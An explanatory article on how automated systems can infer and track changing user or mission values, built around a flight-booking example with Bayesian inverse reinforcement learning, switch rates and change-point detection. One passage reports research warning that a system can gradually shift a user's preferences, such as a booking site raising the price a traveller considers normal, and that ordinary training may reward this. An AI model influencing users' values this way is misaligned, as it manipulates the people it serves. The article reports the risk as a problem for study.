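# Dynamic Value Alignment: Whether Automated Systems Can Infer and Adapt to Changing User or Mission Values in Real Time

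## What it means to follow changing values

Dynamic value alignment means keeping an automated system's priorities matched to those of a person or a mission while those priorities change. A flight booking shows the problem on a small scale. Flight A costs $180 and takes 9 hours; flight B costs $420 and takes 3. A traveller might value an hour of her time at $15 on holiday and at $80 on a business trip. Adding the value of the hours to the price of the ticket gives what each flight really costs her (all the numbers are invented):

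| Flight | Price | Hours | Total at $15 an hour (leisure) | Total at $80 an hour (business) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $180 | 9 | $315 | $900 |
| B | $420 | 3 | $465 | $660 |

Flight A is $240 cheaper than flight B but takes six hours longer, so the traveller should choose A only if she values her time at less than $40 an hour. She does on holiday, but not on business. A booking system that has learned only from her holidays will pick A for the business trip and leave her $240 worse off once her time is counted, although the flights haven't changed.

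A military unit searching a row of buildings faces a trade-off of the same form, between speed and safety. Going straight in saves time, while sending protection in first costs time and may save a life. If the unit is trying to reach a hostage before a deadline, speed counts for more. If nothing is urgent and the next building may hold a bomb, safety does, and a mission can pass from one situation to the other between two doors. (The US defence research agency DARPA has a programme, In the Moment, on matching automated decisions to human priorities.)

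### Values, goals and weights

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found "values", "goals" and "preferences" used interchangeably throughout. It suggests distinguishing the three terms. Values, such as thrift or reliability, are the most general. Goals apply values to a particular situation, such as reaching Boston by Tuesday morning. Preferences rank the available options, as when the traveller prefers option B to option A. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes relatively stable principles from the trade-offs people make when pursuing them in context.

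A computer needs something more definite. Value weights are numbers saying how much a person cares about each objective, and a reward function is a rule that scores outcomes, usually as a weighted sum of objectives. For the traveller:

reward = −(price in dollars) − w × (hours)

where w is 15 or 80. The weight on price is simply 1. Only the ratio of the two weights decides which flight wins, since doubling both would double both totals and leave the order alone.

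A value shift is a change in the weights themselves. If flight B drops to $250, the holidaymaker's total for it falls to $295 and she should switch to B, but her weights have not changed. They also stay the same if she switches because she has heard that flight A's connection often fails. This distinction is hard to keep in practice. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that existing methods fit a reward function to people's feedback, so the function includes whatever affected that feedback, such as mood, appetite or a false belief. Someone who has just eaten breakfast does not want an assistant to serve another one, and it would be odd to call that a change of values. Carroll and colleagues agree that such factors should generally not count, but they think that separating them all from preferences is very difficult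 and that any attempt involves a judgement about what ought to count.

### Four kinds of change

The traveller's apparent weights can change for at least four reasons, and a system should not treat them alike.

The most common kind of change is probably a switch of context while the underlying values stay the same. McKinlay and colleagues note that context can change from one decision to the next. They give the example of a care robot that may need different priorities with a patient than with a nurse or a relative, and may have to switch in the time it takes to move between rooms.

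A new instruction from someone entitled to give it can restrict a user's choices without changing her values. If the traveller's employer forbids tickets above $300, flight B is ruled out, but her working hour is still worth $80 to her. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) describes a manager who tells an employee to withhold some information from a client during negotiations. The employee values transparency but complies. Tzeng and Dignum treat this as a short-term compromise, after which people tend to return to their own values. An assistant would be wrong to infer that the employee cares little for honesty. It needs to record who gave the instruction and when it expires, and keep the weights it assigns to the employee's values unchanged.

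People also discover what they want. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) takes up economist Charles Plott's 1996 idea that people learn their own needs through reflection and practice, so their choices become more consistent. The paper suggests that this matters most in unfamiliar settings, where people have to learn the rules as well as what they want, and less in routine shopping. Someone on her first business trip may book A, arrive exhausted, and never do it again. Her early choice was poor evidence of what she would want with experience, which is a reason to treat conclusions drawn from such choices as tentative.

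Values can also drift slowly, with or without outside influence. McKinlay and colleagues contrast quick changes in context with changes in a society's values, which take years, decades or even centuries. Men once duelled over insults to their honour; people still understand honour, but many countries now outlaw duelling. Outside influence can change values much faster, and it may come from the system itself. A booking site that always lists fast flights first could gradually raise the price a traveller considers normal, then treat the result as her own preference. Carroll and colleagues argue that ordinary training methods can reward a system for this sort of influence.

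A single booking of flight B could have any of these explanations. She may be travelling for work, or her boss may have told her to be there by noon. She may have learned that nine-hour journeys ruin the following day, or she may have given in to repeated advertising.

### Changing values or a hidden context

The traveller who valued an hour at $15 in July and $80 in September can be described as having changed her values, but she can equally be described as having followed one rule all along (an hour is worth $15 on holiday and $80 at work) while only the trip changed. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) formalise the second description in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They write a person's utility as u(a, z), where a is the option, here the flight, and z is the hidden context, here the purpose of the trip. Hidden context means anything that affects the person's judgement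 but that the learning system does not receive as input.

The same bookings fit both descriptions, but the system has to learn different things in each case. If the weights change, it must estimate the current weight and how fast weights change, and rely on old bookings less as they age. If the context changes, it must learn two weights and how to tell which applies, perhaps from a calendar entry or from who is paying. Old bookings then remain useful, because past holidays are still evidence about holidays, and the system can switch weights before the traveller has made a single choice. But calendar entries will not show when the holiday weight itself changes, for instance after a pay rise.

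A system that does neither will average over the contexts. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating the others. Suppose that six trips in ten are holidays. Flight A then wins 60% of the comparisons, and the learner ranks it first. But A costs her an average of $549 over all ten trips and B costs $543, so a learner that averaged costs would have chosen B. Either choice is wrong on at least four trips in ten. As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues have the learner estimate a spread of scores for each option instead of a single score. On chatbot data that mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness, this method detected the hidden context.

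Even a complete list of contexts, including the difference between a person's earlier and later selves, would not decide which self the system should serve when the two disagree about the same choice. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no single way of acting is best according to every reward function the person might come to have. The traveller is an easy case because her preferences about both trips are the same on holiday and at work. Even on the beach, she would choose flight B for next month's client meeting.

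### Inferring, detecting, asking, adapting

Following the traveller's changing values takes four separate abilities. The system has to infer her weights from what she says and does, detect when they change, and decide whether the evidence is good enough to act on without asking her first. It then has to adapt by changing every part of the plan that depended on the old weights, including the hotel it chose to go with flight A.

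A system can be good at one of these and bad at the next. An assistant may estimate her holiday weight correctly but never notice that she now travels for work. Or it may notice the change but rebook only half the trip. Detection can go wrong in two ways. Detection delay is the number of observations or turns between a value shift and the system's response, and a false switch is an adaptation to a shift that never happened. Reducing one tends to increase the other.

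A system's inferences about a user's values start from its own defaults. Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested four LLM agents, which are large language models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. They gave the agents 14 tasks, including booking a flight, on copies of real websites. When the instructions stated no values or preferences, the agents leaned towards frugality and took the shortest path through the site, so an agent of this kind may well begin by assuming that every user is frugal. Stated values steered the agents, but discount labels and advertisements often overrode this effect.

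### What real time requires

Adapting in real time means that the new weights take effect before the next decision that depends on them. A booking assistant has until the traveller pays, and a search unit has until it reaches the next door. Evidence is often scarce because the system may see only one or two choices before that deadline.

This is why learning a fixed preference during use is a different problem from tracking one that changes. If the weight is fixed, every observation counts equally and the estimate improves as they accumulate. If the weight can change, old observations can make the estimate less accurate. Suppose a simple learner can read the traveller's hourly value off each trip and averages everything it has seen. After twenty holidays, its average is $15. She then starts travelling only for work, and it takes thirteen business trips for the average to pass $40, when the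 learner starts to choose B. A learner that averages only the last three trips passes $40 after two business trips, but two untypical holidays can also make it switch wrongly.

Much of the work on "real-time" or "dynamic" alignment concerns values that are fixed or nearly so. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) refers to robots "inferring and adapting to their users' objectives as they go", which could mean either fixed or changing objectives. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), a robot learned how a person weighted health and time during a simulated reconnaissance mission, but the study modelled those weights as constant.

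*Dynamic value alignment through preference aggregation of multiple objectives* (Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo, 2023) describes a traffic-light controller that polls the drivers on the incoming lanes every five seconds and turns their votes into weights on competing objectives. The motivating example is drivers who start out favouring sustainability but change their minds when they are stuck at a permanent red light. In the simulation, however, each driver's preference is fixed, and the weights change because different cars arrive. The simulation therefore tests whether the controller can adapt to changing weights, but it hardly tests inference or detection, because the drivers supply those weights through their votes.

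In their review, McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment more broadly, as an ongoing process of identifying values, putting them into operation in a given context, and calibrating them through evaluation, feedback and adjustment. If calibration shows that the system missed a value or that a value has changed, the designers return to identification. The process also includes people adapting to the system. On this view, a system that matches its users' values at launch will not stay matched without upkeep. They found that researchers had neglected calibration, the part that deals with change. However, their search stopped at November 2023, so it missed most of the work on LLM agents.

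### The objection that only goals can be aligned

Some researchers doubt that a machine can follow values at all. In *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust*, Hunt, Baber and colleagues (2023) study teams of people and robots and distinguish between legal principles, values and goals. For a bomb-disposal team, the goal is to defuse the bomb. Legal principles could mean defusing it without loss of life. Social values might recommend defusing it even if someone dies, provided that this saves many others, and team values might accept a loss that leaves the team able to continue. Hunt and colleagues believe that robots and people can align on goals and principles. But they argue that values are shared preferences, which vary too much with context for anyone to codify them clearly enough to judge an action by. They write, "Expressing 'values' in contextualized goal priorities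 remains the province of human actors".

That sentence applies to the booking example, because a value weight is a contextualised goal priority. If it is right, the traveller should supply the $80 figure and the system should never try to infer it.

Yet they accept goal alignment, and they treat working out a teammate's goals from their activity as a case of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Their list of trust measures also includes robots inferring the goal priorities of individuals and of the team. A system that infers from a unit slowing down that safety now outranks speed does much the same. It does not need to codify justice or the worth of a life. People still judge which priorities matter most, and the system keeps an estimate of their judgement.

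This reply is less convincing for the bomb. The team may never have faced that trade-off, leaving no past behaviour to infer from, and a wrong estimate could kill someone. Designers also choose which objectives get a weight, so a consideration they left out will distort the other weights or be ignored. Hunt and colleagues offer an argument and a planned experiment, but no results yet on how often such cases arise. The objection looks weak for flights because the choice comes up often, the traveller can inspect the booking before she pays, and a mistake costs a few hundred dollars.

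## Inferring a person's trade-off from their choices

A booking system has data on the flight a traveller booked and the ones she passed over, but not on what an hour is worth to her. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from those choices to the weights on time and money that would explain them.

If people always took the option they valued most, one booking of flight A over flight B would show only that the traveller values her time at less than $40 an hour. The figure could be $15 or $39. To narrow the range, the system would have to watch her choose between other flights. If flight B cost $300, for example, the break-even value would fall to $20 an hour, so booking A again would show that she values her time at less than $20.

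But real travellers misread departure times or click on the first result, and under this strict rule a single mistake would permanently eliminate the true weight. Standard methods therefore use a noisy-choice model, which assumes that people usually pick the option they value more.

### From a choice to a belief

The Bayesian form of IRL gives every candidate weight a probability and revises those probabilities after each choice. Suppose the system considers only two hourly values, $15 (leisure) and $80 (business), and starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. It then needs to know how likely each kind of traveller is to book each flight. The usual formula is

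P(x | w) = exp(−β × C(x, w)) / Σ exp(−β × C(y, w))

Here w is the value of an hour, x is the flight she booked, and Σ sums the expression over every flight y on offer. C(x, w) is the flight's total cost to her, which is its price plus w times its hours. β is her choice sensitivity, or how strongly a difference in total cost affects what she picks. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she more reliably picks the flight with the lowest total cost.

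Let β be 0.01 per dollar. On holiday, flight A's total is $150 lower than flight B's, so she books A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 0.82. On business, A's total is $240 higher, and the probability drops to 1 / (1 + exp(2.4)), or about 0.08.

Now she books A. Bayes' rule turns the two probabilities into a new belief:

P(w | x) = P(x | w) × P(w) / Σ P(x | v) × P(v)

P(w) is the belief before the booking, P(w | x) is the belief after it, and the sum runs over every candidate value v. For leisure this gives 0.82 × 0.5 / (0.82 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 0.5), or about 0.91, which becomes the starting belief for her next booking. A second booking of A would raise it to 0.99, while a booking of B would lower it to 0.66. Both calculations assume that her weight was the same for both bookings. A system that allows for changing weights also needs an assumption about how often they change.

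The result depends heavily on β. If the traveller is so careless that β is 0.001, the first booking of A raises the belief in leisure to just 0.55. The system cannot tell from one booking whether she is careful or careless, so it has to estimate β from how consistently she chooses over many bookings, or use a value estimated from other people.

Most tasks take more than one step. A unit that stops to send protection ahead loses time now to guard against what may happen behind the next door. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives the version of the formula for such tasks. It replaces the negative of the cost with Q(s, a), the total reward a person can expect from taking action a in situation s and then acting as she usually does. The update stays the same, but the system now needs a model of what each action leads to, and it must assume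 that the person shares it.

### Why one choice fits many values

Even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour would not settle what she values. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that moves from one place to another. It may like the second place or dislike the first. They also set out a formula for all the reward functions that fit a given pattern of noisy choices. Without its time steps, it reads

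r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γ × E[ν(s′)]

where π(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in situation s, s′ is the situation that follows, E is the average over what may follow, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The trouble comes from ν, which can attach any number at all to each situation. Whatever ν adds to the reward in one situation, it takes away at the step before, so the additions cancel out along every route and behaviour stays the same. There are infinitely many ways to choose ν, and so infinitely many reward functions that fit. When rewards can also change over time, the same ambiguity can arise at every step.

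The booking system avoids this only because its designer decided in advance that travellers care about price and hours, and that an hour is worth either $15 or $80. Those restrictions do much of the work. They also make the system overconfident when something outside them drives a choice. In the first four rows below, the traveller is on holiday and her hour is worth $15 throughout:

| Situation | Total for A | Total for B | Probability that she books B |
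|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary holiday | $315 | $465 | 0.18 |
| B's fare falls to $250 | $315 | $295 | 0.55 |
| She expects that A may be cancelled | $515 | $465 | 0.62 |
| She must reach a wedding before A lands | not possible | $465 | 1 |
| Business trip, at $80 an hour | $900 | $660 | 0.92 |

The fare is the easiest of these to handle, because the system can observe it and include it in the formula. When B costs $420, booking it raises the probability of "business" from 0.5 to 0.83. At $250, the probability should rise only to 0.64, since many holidaymakers would take B at that price too. A system that records which flight she took but not what the flights cost that day will get this wrong.

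Beliefs are harder. In the third row, she believes there is a one-in-four chance of a cancellation that would cost her $800, which adds $200 to A's total. The airline's real cancellation rate doesn't help the system, because she acts on her own estimate, even if it comes from one angry review. In the fourth row, she has to book B to get to the wedding on time. A business traveller with the same deadline would also book B, so the booking gives no evidence of her hourly value and the system's belief should stay at 0.5. A system that doesn't know about the wedding will move to 0.83. On her next holiday, it may then recommend B, which would cost her $150 more than A once her time is counted.

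More choices of the same kind can strengthen a wrong inference. If the traveller is a holidaymaker who books flight B twice because she distrusts flight A, the system's estimated probability that she is travelling on business rises above 0.96. Choices of a different kind are more useful. Someone who books the fast flight, then the cheapest hotel and the slow bus from the airport, probably chose the flight for some reason other than the value of her time.

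### People who are still learning what they like

So far the traveller has known what each flight would be like, but on her first business trip she may not know. Giles and Chan studied IRL when the person is still learning. They used simulated people, so they could set the true reward and check whether the inference recovered it.

A simulated learner starts with the same estimate for every action. After trying an action, it adjusts that action's estimate towards the result, then makes its next choice by applying the noisy-choice formula to its current estimates. To infer the learner's reward, the system replays the history once for each candidate reward. At each step, it calculates what someone with that reward would have learned so far and how likely they would be to make the next choice.

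In Giles and Chan's smallest example, one action usually yields an apple and the other usually yields a banana, but with some probability the outcome switches. If that probability is one half, an expert who knows the odds has no reason to prefer either action, so her choices reveal nothing about which fruit she likes. A learner who doesn't know the odds also reveals nothing with her first choice, but if she gets a banana and then tries the other action, she probably wanted an apple. Giles and Chan found that the learner reveals more than the expert when outcomes are unreliable, and less when they are reliable.

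A larger test used a five-by-five grid with a hole and two reward squares, each worth between 0 and 4 points, which makes 25 possible reward functions. A system guessing at random would give the true one a probability of 4%. Giles and Chan ran the test 150 times, and the system watched 181 attempts in each run. When it treated a learner as an expert, or an expert as a learner, it ended up giving the true reward function a probability barely above 4%. The early attempts misled it most. Modelling the learning roughly did much less harm. When the learner's rule was in the middle of the range tested, the system still gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20% under most wrong assumptions about that rule.

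A traveller who switches to B after one exhausting business trip on A is a learner of this kind. The bad journey and the switch together may reveal more about the value she puts on an hour than her first booking did, but only if the system has information about her exhaustion, which a booking record won't contain. Giles and Chan acknowledge that real people may not learn the way their simulated ones do. Their results support letting people practise before recording their choices, a simple precaution already common in IRL experiments.

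### People who misjudge the system

A person can know exactly what she wants and still ask for the wrong thing because she is mistaken about what the system can or will do. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) argues that this is a basic cause of misspecified objectives and that most work on value alignment overlooks it. In its example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea and tells it to fetch the ladder, climb to the top of the cupboard, take down the good tea leaves and brew them. The robot cannot climb ladders. If it takes the request for tea literally, it will use the stale leaves at the bottom of the cupboard, and if it tries to follow her instructions, it will fail.

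Their method, which they call human-aware goal alignment, uses her plan as evidence. The robot first simulates the plan in her picture of the robot, where it can climb, and lists everything that would be true at the end. There would be tea, the tea would contain good leaves, and the robot would have used the ladder. Her real goal must be somewhere in that list. If the robot can bring about the whole list in its own way, it does so and asks nothing. Otherwise it has to work out which items she cares about, and here the noisy-choice model returns:

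P(f is part of the goal) ∝ exp(−β × |cost of her plan − cost of the cheapest plan that achieves f|)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", f is one item on the list, and both plans must also achieve the goal she stated. A plan's cost is the number of steps it would take according to her picture of the robot. Plain tea wouldn't need a ladder, so fetching one makes sense only if she wants something extra. She may want good leaves, or she may want the robot to use the ladder. The formula cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the robot has to ask. Once she says she doesn't care about the ladder, it can look for another way to reach the good leaves.

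Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on 25 problems from a planning competition. They deleted one item from each goal to stand for what the user forgot to mention, and removed some of the rules from the user's picture of the robot. In 13 of the problems, the robot found a plan that was guaranteed to satisfy the hidden goal without asking anything. In one of the others, it asked about 29 questions on average, out of a possible 55, and in a domain about stacking blocks it asked nearly as many as a robot that went through the whole list. Even in the cup of tea example, it asked 4.2 questions on average. The users were simulated, and the robot had an exact copy of each user's mistaken beliefs, which no real system will have.

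Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, relax that last assumption. Their system needs only a set of pictures of the task that the user might have. They focus on things people don't mention because they think them unavoidable. For example, a tourist who doesn't know that the city has a metro asks for a route to the art museum. She wants to see the river and the centre on the way, but doesn't mention either because she thinks every route passes through them. The metro would take her to the museum without passing either. The system therefore looks for places that every route would pass through in at least one of the possible pictures, checks which of them it can include, and asks about the rest only as needed. In a simulated maze with 64 positions, it asked 3.2 questions on average, against 11.6 for a system that asked about every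 such place, but in a layout of four connected rooms it saved no questions.

Tulli and colleagues also showed 54 people two robots, one that asked a single targeted question and another that asked about everything. About 69% would rather buy the first. Both methods assume that users answer such questions correctly, but in the same study only 68% of participants' answers matched the ones that would have led to the best plan, and nearly everyone got a question about loading coffee beans wrong.

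A traveller searching for flights can make the same mistake as the tourist. She asks for the cheapest ticket, assuming it will leave from her local airport. The system offers a flight from an airport two hours away, and she chooses a more expensive one nearby instead. If the system doesn't account for the drive, it will conclude that she cares less about price than she said.

### Cues that come before the first choice

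All of these methods need observed behaviour, but a system usually has to make a recommendation before it has any. If leisure and business trips are equally likely and the booking system has no other information, it should recommend flight B, whose total averages $562.50 against $607.50 for A, even though B is the wrong choice for every leisure trip.

Contextual cues can improve on even odds. Suppose an employer's card pays for 80% of business trips and 2% of holidays. The card is 40 times as likely on a business trip, so seeing it raises the belief in "business" from 0.5 to 0.98. Seeing a booking of B would have raised it only to 0.83, and too late to help with the flight. Dates and companions work the same way. *Large Language Models for Travel Behavior Prediction* (2023), which concerns everyday journeys, includes a prompt that tells a language model that someone travelling alone is probably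 going to work and that weekend trips are more likely to be social or for shopping. Airlines have used a "Saturday rule" to separate business passengers from leisure ones since the beginning of fare pricing, according to *A machine learning approach to itinerary-level booking prediction in competitive airline markets* (2021). The cheap fare typically required a Saturday night away, which most business travellers didn't want.

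Travel platforms have a particular need for cues about what a customer currently wants. In *Learning to Match*, Mavridis, Estevez and Bernardi (2018) report that most Booking.com customers travel only once or twice a year. Their preferences may have changed by the time they return, so old bookings are usually of little use. Few customers state the purpose of their trip, and many skip the fields that would reveal it. The company therefore built models that guess the context (business, leisure, a family trip) as early in the search as possible. Parents, for example, often forget to enter their children and find out late that the property has no room for them. When the model detects a likely family, the site only reminds the user to fill in that field, so a wrong guess does little harm.

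Mavridis and colleagues also describe models of how flexible a customer is about price, location or dates, which come close to value weights. Flexibility itself was difficult to define. A customer might count as flexible about dates because she looks at many dates, because she books different dates from those she first searched, or because she would move her trip for a much better deal. Each definition leads to a different prediction problem, and a model can do well on one of them without measuring what she would give up for a cheaper week.

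Amadeus, which supplies booking technology to the travel industry, has offered trip-purpose prediction as a service to developers. According to its guide, *Itinerary Management*, the model uses the two cities, the flight dates and the date of the search. In the guide's example, someone searches in June for a flight from New York to Madrid for eleven nights in December, and the model classes the trip as leisure with a probability of 0.997. The guide doesn't report how often such predictions are correct. This matters if the probability is used as the starting belief in a Bayesian update, because an overconfident starting belief can outweigh the traveller's actual choices. Starting from 0.997, it would take four choices that each favoured business as strongly as booking flight B does before business became the more likely explanation.

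Félix, Cunha and Almeida (2024), in *Is it a work or leisure travel?*, trained three language models to tell work trips from leisure trips using 639,997 labelled English reviews on TripAdvisor. The best model was right about 82% of the time. A program that labelled every review "leisure" would have been right more often, because 87.67% of the reviews came from leisure trips, but it would have missed every work trip. On macro-F1, which weights both classes equally, it would have scored about 47 out of 100, compared with the model's 70. The text therefore contains some information about a trip's purpose, but less than Félix and colleagues suggest when they speak of strong predictive capabilities. Some reviews contain none, such as one by a work traveller who describes only a museum's free exhibits. People write reviews after the trip, so this method could not help with the booking itself, though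 it could label past trips for a system to learn from.

The largest dataset here belongs to ARC, the Airlines Reporting Corporation, which settles tickets sold by US travel agencies. ARC (2023) announced a classifier of business and leisure trips trained on 135 million passenger journeys from 2022. Its research director told Business Travel News, for *As Measures Evolve Corp Trips Proving Tricky to Define Hard to Count*, that ARC counts corporate trips by looking at length of stay, how far ahead the traveller booked, how many people share the booking and whether it fell under a corporate contract. He added that some trips mix work and leisure so thoroughly that ARC puts them in neither category. A consultant quoted in the same article estimates that, on average, about 10% of bookings go through channels where nobody can identify them as corporate.

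Mixed trips are also a problem for a booking system, which cannot leave them out. Someone who flies out for a Thursday meeting and stays for the weekend may value an hour at $80 on the way there and $15 on the way back, so a single label for the whole trip will be wrong for one of the flights. Even when the label is correct, the weight to put on time is uncertain. A freelancer who pays her own fares might value a working hour at $30, in which case she should still take flight A, even though her trip is clearly for business.

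## Detecting that the trade-off has changed

The Bayesian update for the two flights treats every booking as evidence about a single unchanging weight, so a long history is very hard to overturn. Suppose the system starts from even odds and the traveller books flight A six times. A leisure traveller is 9.8 times as likely as a business traveller to book A (0.818 against 0.083), so the odds on leisure rise to 9.8 to the sixth power, or about 900,000 to one. She then takes a new job and flies only for work. A business traveller is 5.0 times as likely as a leisure traveller to book B (0.917 against 0.182). Eight bookings of B multiply the odds on business by about 400,000, but leisure is still more probable. The ninth raises the factor to about two million, and the probability of business to 0.69.

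The delay grows with the length of the history. After 20 holidays instead of six, the same learner would need 29 bookings of B. Until then it would keep recommending A, and if it made the bookings itself, it would never collect the evidence that she now prefers B.

### Adding a switch rate

To allow for change, the system needs a switch rate, the assumed probability that her weights change between one trip and the next. Before each trip, it uses this rate to move some of its belief across:

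P(business on the next trip) = (1 − h) × P(business) + h × P(leisure)

Here h is the switch rate. The first term is the probability that she was already travelling on business and still is, and the second is the probability that she has switched from leisure. The result becomes the starting belief for Bayes' rule when her next booking arrives.

With h at 0.1, six bookings of A reduce the probability of business to 0.012, compared with about one in 900,000 for the learner that assumes fixed weights. Allowing for a switch before the seventh trip raises it to 0.110, and a booking of B then raises it to 0.383. Allowing for a switch before the eighth trip raises it to 0.406, and a second booking of B raises it to 0.775. Business therefore becomes more likely than not after two bookings of B, instead of the nine needed when the weights are assumed fixed.

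*Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* (Glaze, Kable and Gold, 2015) derives the same rule for any choice between two possible sources of evidence, and shows why the length of the history stops mattering. However many holidays she has taken, the odds on leisure before the next trip can never exceed (1 − h)/h, where h is the switch rate. At a switch rate of 0.1, the limit is nine to one. A booking of B shifts the odds by a factor of five, so it takes two bookings to overcome that limit. At 0.3, the limit is only 2.3 to one, so a single booking is enough.

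A faster response makes mistakes more likely, because a leisure traveller books B about 18% of the time by chance:

| Switch rate per trip | Bookings of B needed after six of A | Chance that a holidaymaker books B that many times in a row within 20 trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | almost none |
| 0.01 | 3 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 98% |

At a switch rate of 0.3, the system favours whichever kind of trip matches her last booking, so it makes a false switch after nearly one holiday in five. At 0.1, false switches are rarer, and a single booking of A is enough to undo one. But a real business traveller also books A 8% of the time, and that booking returns the system to "leisure" just as easily. The largest gain comes from allowing for any change at all, since a switch rate of just 0.01 cuts the detection delay from nine bookings to three.

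No setting removes the trade-off, but Glaze and colleagues show that it becomes less severe as each observation carries more information. For example, seeing the employer's card would raise the probability of business travel from 0.110 to 0.83 before the traveller had booked anything. The system would detect the change without delay and could keep a low switch rate to protect against chance bookings. If she said that she was now flying for work, the evidence would be even stronger.

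A platform would have to estimate the switch rate itself from many customers together. A rate of 0.1 means one change every ten trips on average, and with customers who travel as rarely as Booking.com's, it could take five or ten years to observe a single change in one of them. People can learn such rates within a session, at least in a laboratory. Glaze and colleagues had 48 participants judge which of two triangles on a screen had produced each of a series of stars. The true source switched with a probability between 0.05 and 0.95, depending on the block of trials, and nobody told the participants the rate. The rates that best explained their answers had a correlation of 0.72 with the true ones. In over half of the sessions, however, participants received feedback on the correct source at the beginning and end of each block, while a booking system seldom finds out why someone travelled.

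### Gradual, abrupt and recurring changes

The switch-rate calculation works because the designer has already supplied both hourly values. Other methods make different assumptions about what a change looks like.

Discounting reduces the influence of each observation as it ages. The booking system could multiply the logarithm of its odds by 0.8 before adding the evidence from each new trip. This suits slow drift, such as an hourly value that rises from $15 to $25 over several years of pay rises, because recent bookings still roughly reflect the current value and averaging them smooths out chance choices. Discounting is slower to respond to a sudden change: at 0.8, the system needs four bookings of B to overturn six of A, twice as many as with a switch rate of 0.1. Glaze and colleagues found that discounting comes close to their exact rule when each observation is weak evidence, but that simply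 adding the evidence and capping the total comes closer when observations are strong.

A sliding window keeps the most recent observations at full strength and drops the rest. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, put a limit on the error that a window can cause when an observer estimates someone's behaviour from it:

error ≤ 4γ(k − 1)ε / (1 − γ) + 4 ln(|Π|/δ) / (k × T) + 2ε²(k − 1)²

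The window holds k recorded attempts of T steps each. ε is the most that behaviour can change between one attempt and the next, γ is the discount on later rewards, |Π| is the number of behaviour patterns under consideration, and δ controls how often the limit may fail. The middle term shrinks as the window grows, because more data reduce the effect of chance. The other two terms grow, because a longer window includes more outdated behaviour. By this formula, a long window is better when ε is small, but a window of one attempt is best when behaviour can change sharply between attempts.

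The simulated agent in this work had a fixed reward but was still learning how to earn it, as Giles and Chan's learners were. The changes that a window picks up in someone's behaviour may therefore come from learning rather than a shift in values.

Change-point methods estimate when an abrupt change occurred. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) introduced the standard Bayesian version. It keeps a probability for every possible run length, meaning the number of observations since the last change. After each observation, every run either grows by one or ends and restarts at zero, and the probability of ending serves as the switch rate. The method then gives more weight to the run lengths whose data best predicted the new observation. It can run during interaction because it uses only the observations received so far, and dropping the least likely run lengths keeps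 the computation manageable. Adams and MacKay tested it on measurements from a drilled well, daily stock returns from 1972 to 1975, and a century of coal-mining disasters, but not on human preferences.

They assume that the numbers before and after a change are unrelated. This suits a traveller whose hourly value jumps to a level nobody anticipated, because the system doesn't try to fit her new choices to old categories. It is wasteful when she alternates between holidays and work, because at every change the system discards what it had learned and estimates $15 or $80 an hour from scratch.

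A hidden-state model can keep those estimates. It contains a set of modes, each with its own value weights, and the probabilities of moving between them. The calculation with two hourly values is a small example. According to *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021), the run-length calculation is essentially the one used for hidden Markov models, the most common hidden-state models. The practical difference is that when she returns to business travel after a year of holidays, a hidden-state model can restore everything it learned about her as a business traveller, including details that two bookings could not reveal, such as which airports she avoids.

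The designer has to set the number of modes or let the system create new ones. A model with only a $15 mode and an $80 mode would keep switching between them for a traveller whose real value had drifted to $40. If a traveller's leisure and business values both rise with her salary, the model needs separate modes to distinguish the two kinds of trip and discounting within each mode to follow the drift.

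All of these methods depend on their settings. *Confirmatory Bayesian Online Change Point Detection in the Covariance Structure* (2019) reports that the standard change-point method predicts less well when its settings, including the assumed rate of change, are badly chosen, and adds statistical tests to check for a change. The switch rate does not have to be assumed constant. Adams and MacKay also allow the chance of a change to depend on how long the current run has lasted, which would suit a consultant who takes a holiday after every few months of work.

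### Finding several goals in recorded behaviour

The problem is harder in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), where methods usually have to infer the reward functions as well as when one replaces another. Early methods grouped whole demonstrations by goal, which doesn't help when someone changes goals partway through one.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018), Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues explained each demonstration as a series of subgoals. If a person visits several places and then returns to where she started, a single reward function for the whole trip would have to be very complicated, but a few simple ones, each rewarding arrival at a particular place, describe it easily. The model doesn't fix the number of subgoals in advance. It builds on an earlier method that tends to assign each step to a subgoal that already explains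 many others, but sometimes starts a new one. The earlier method ignored the order of the steps, while their model accounts for when and where each step happened. It outperformed the methods they compared it with on all their tasks. It learns from recorded demonstrations, but can also help choose the most useful demonstration to collect next.

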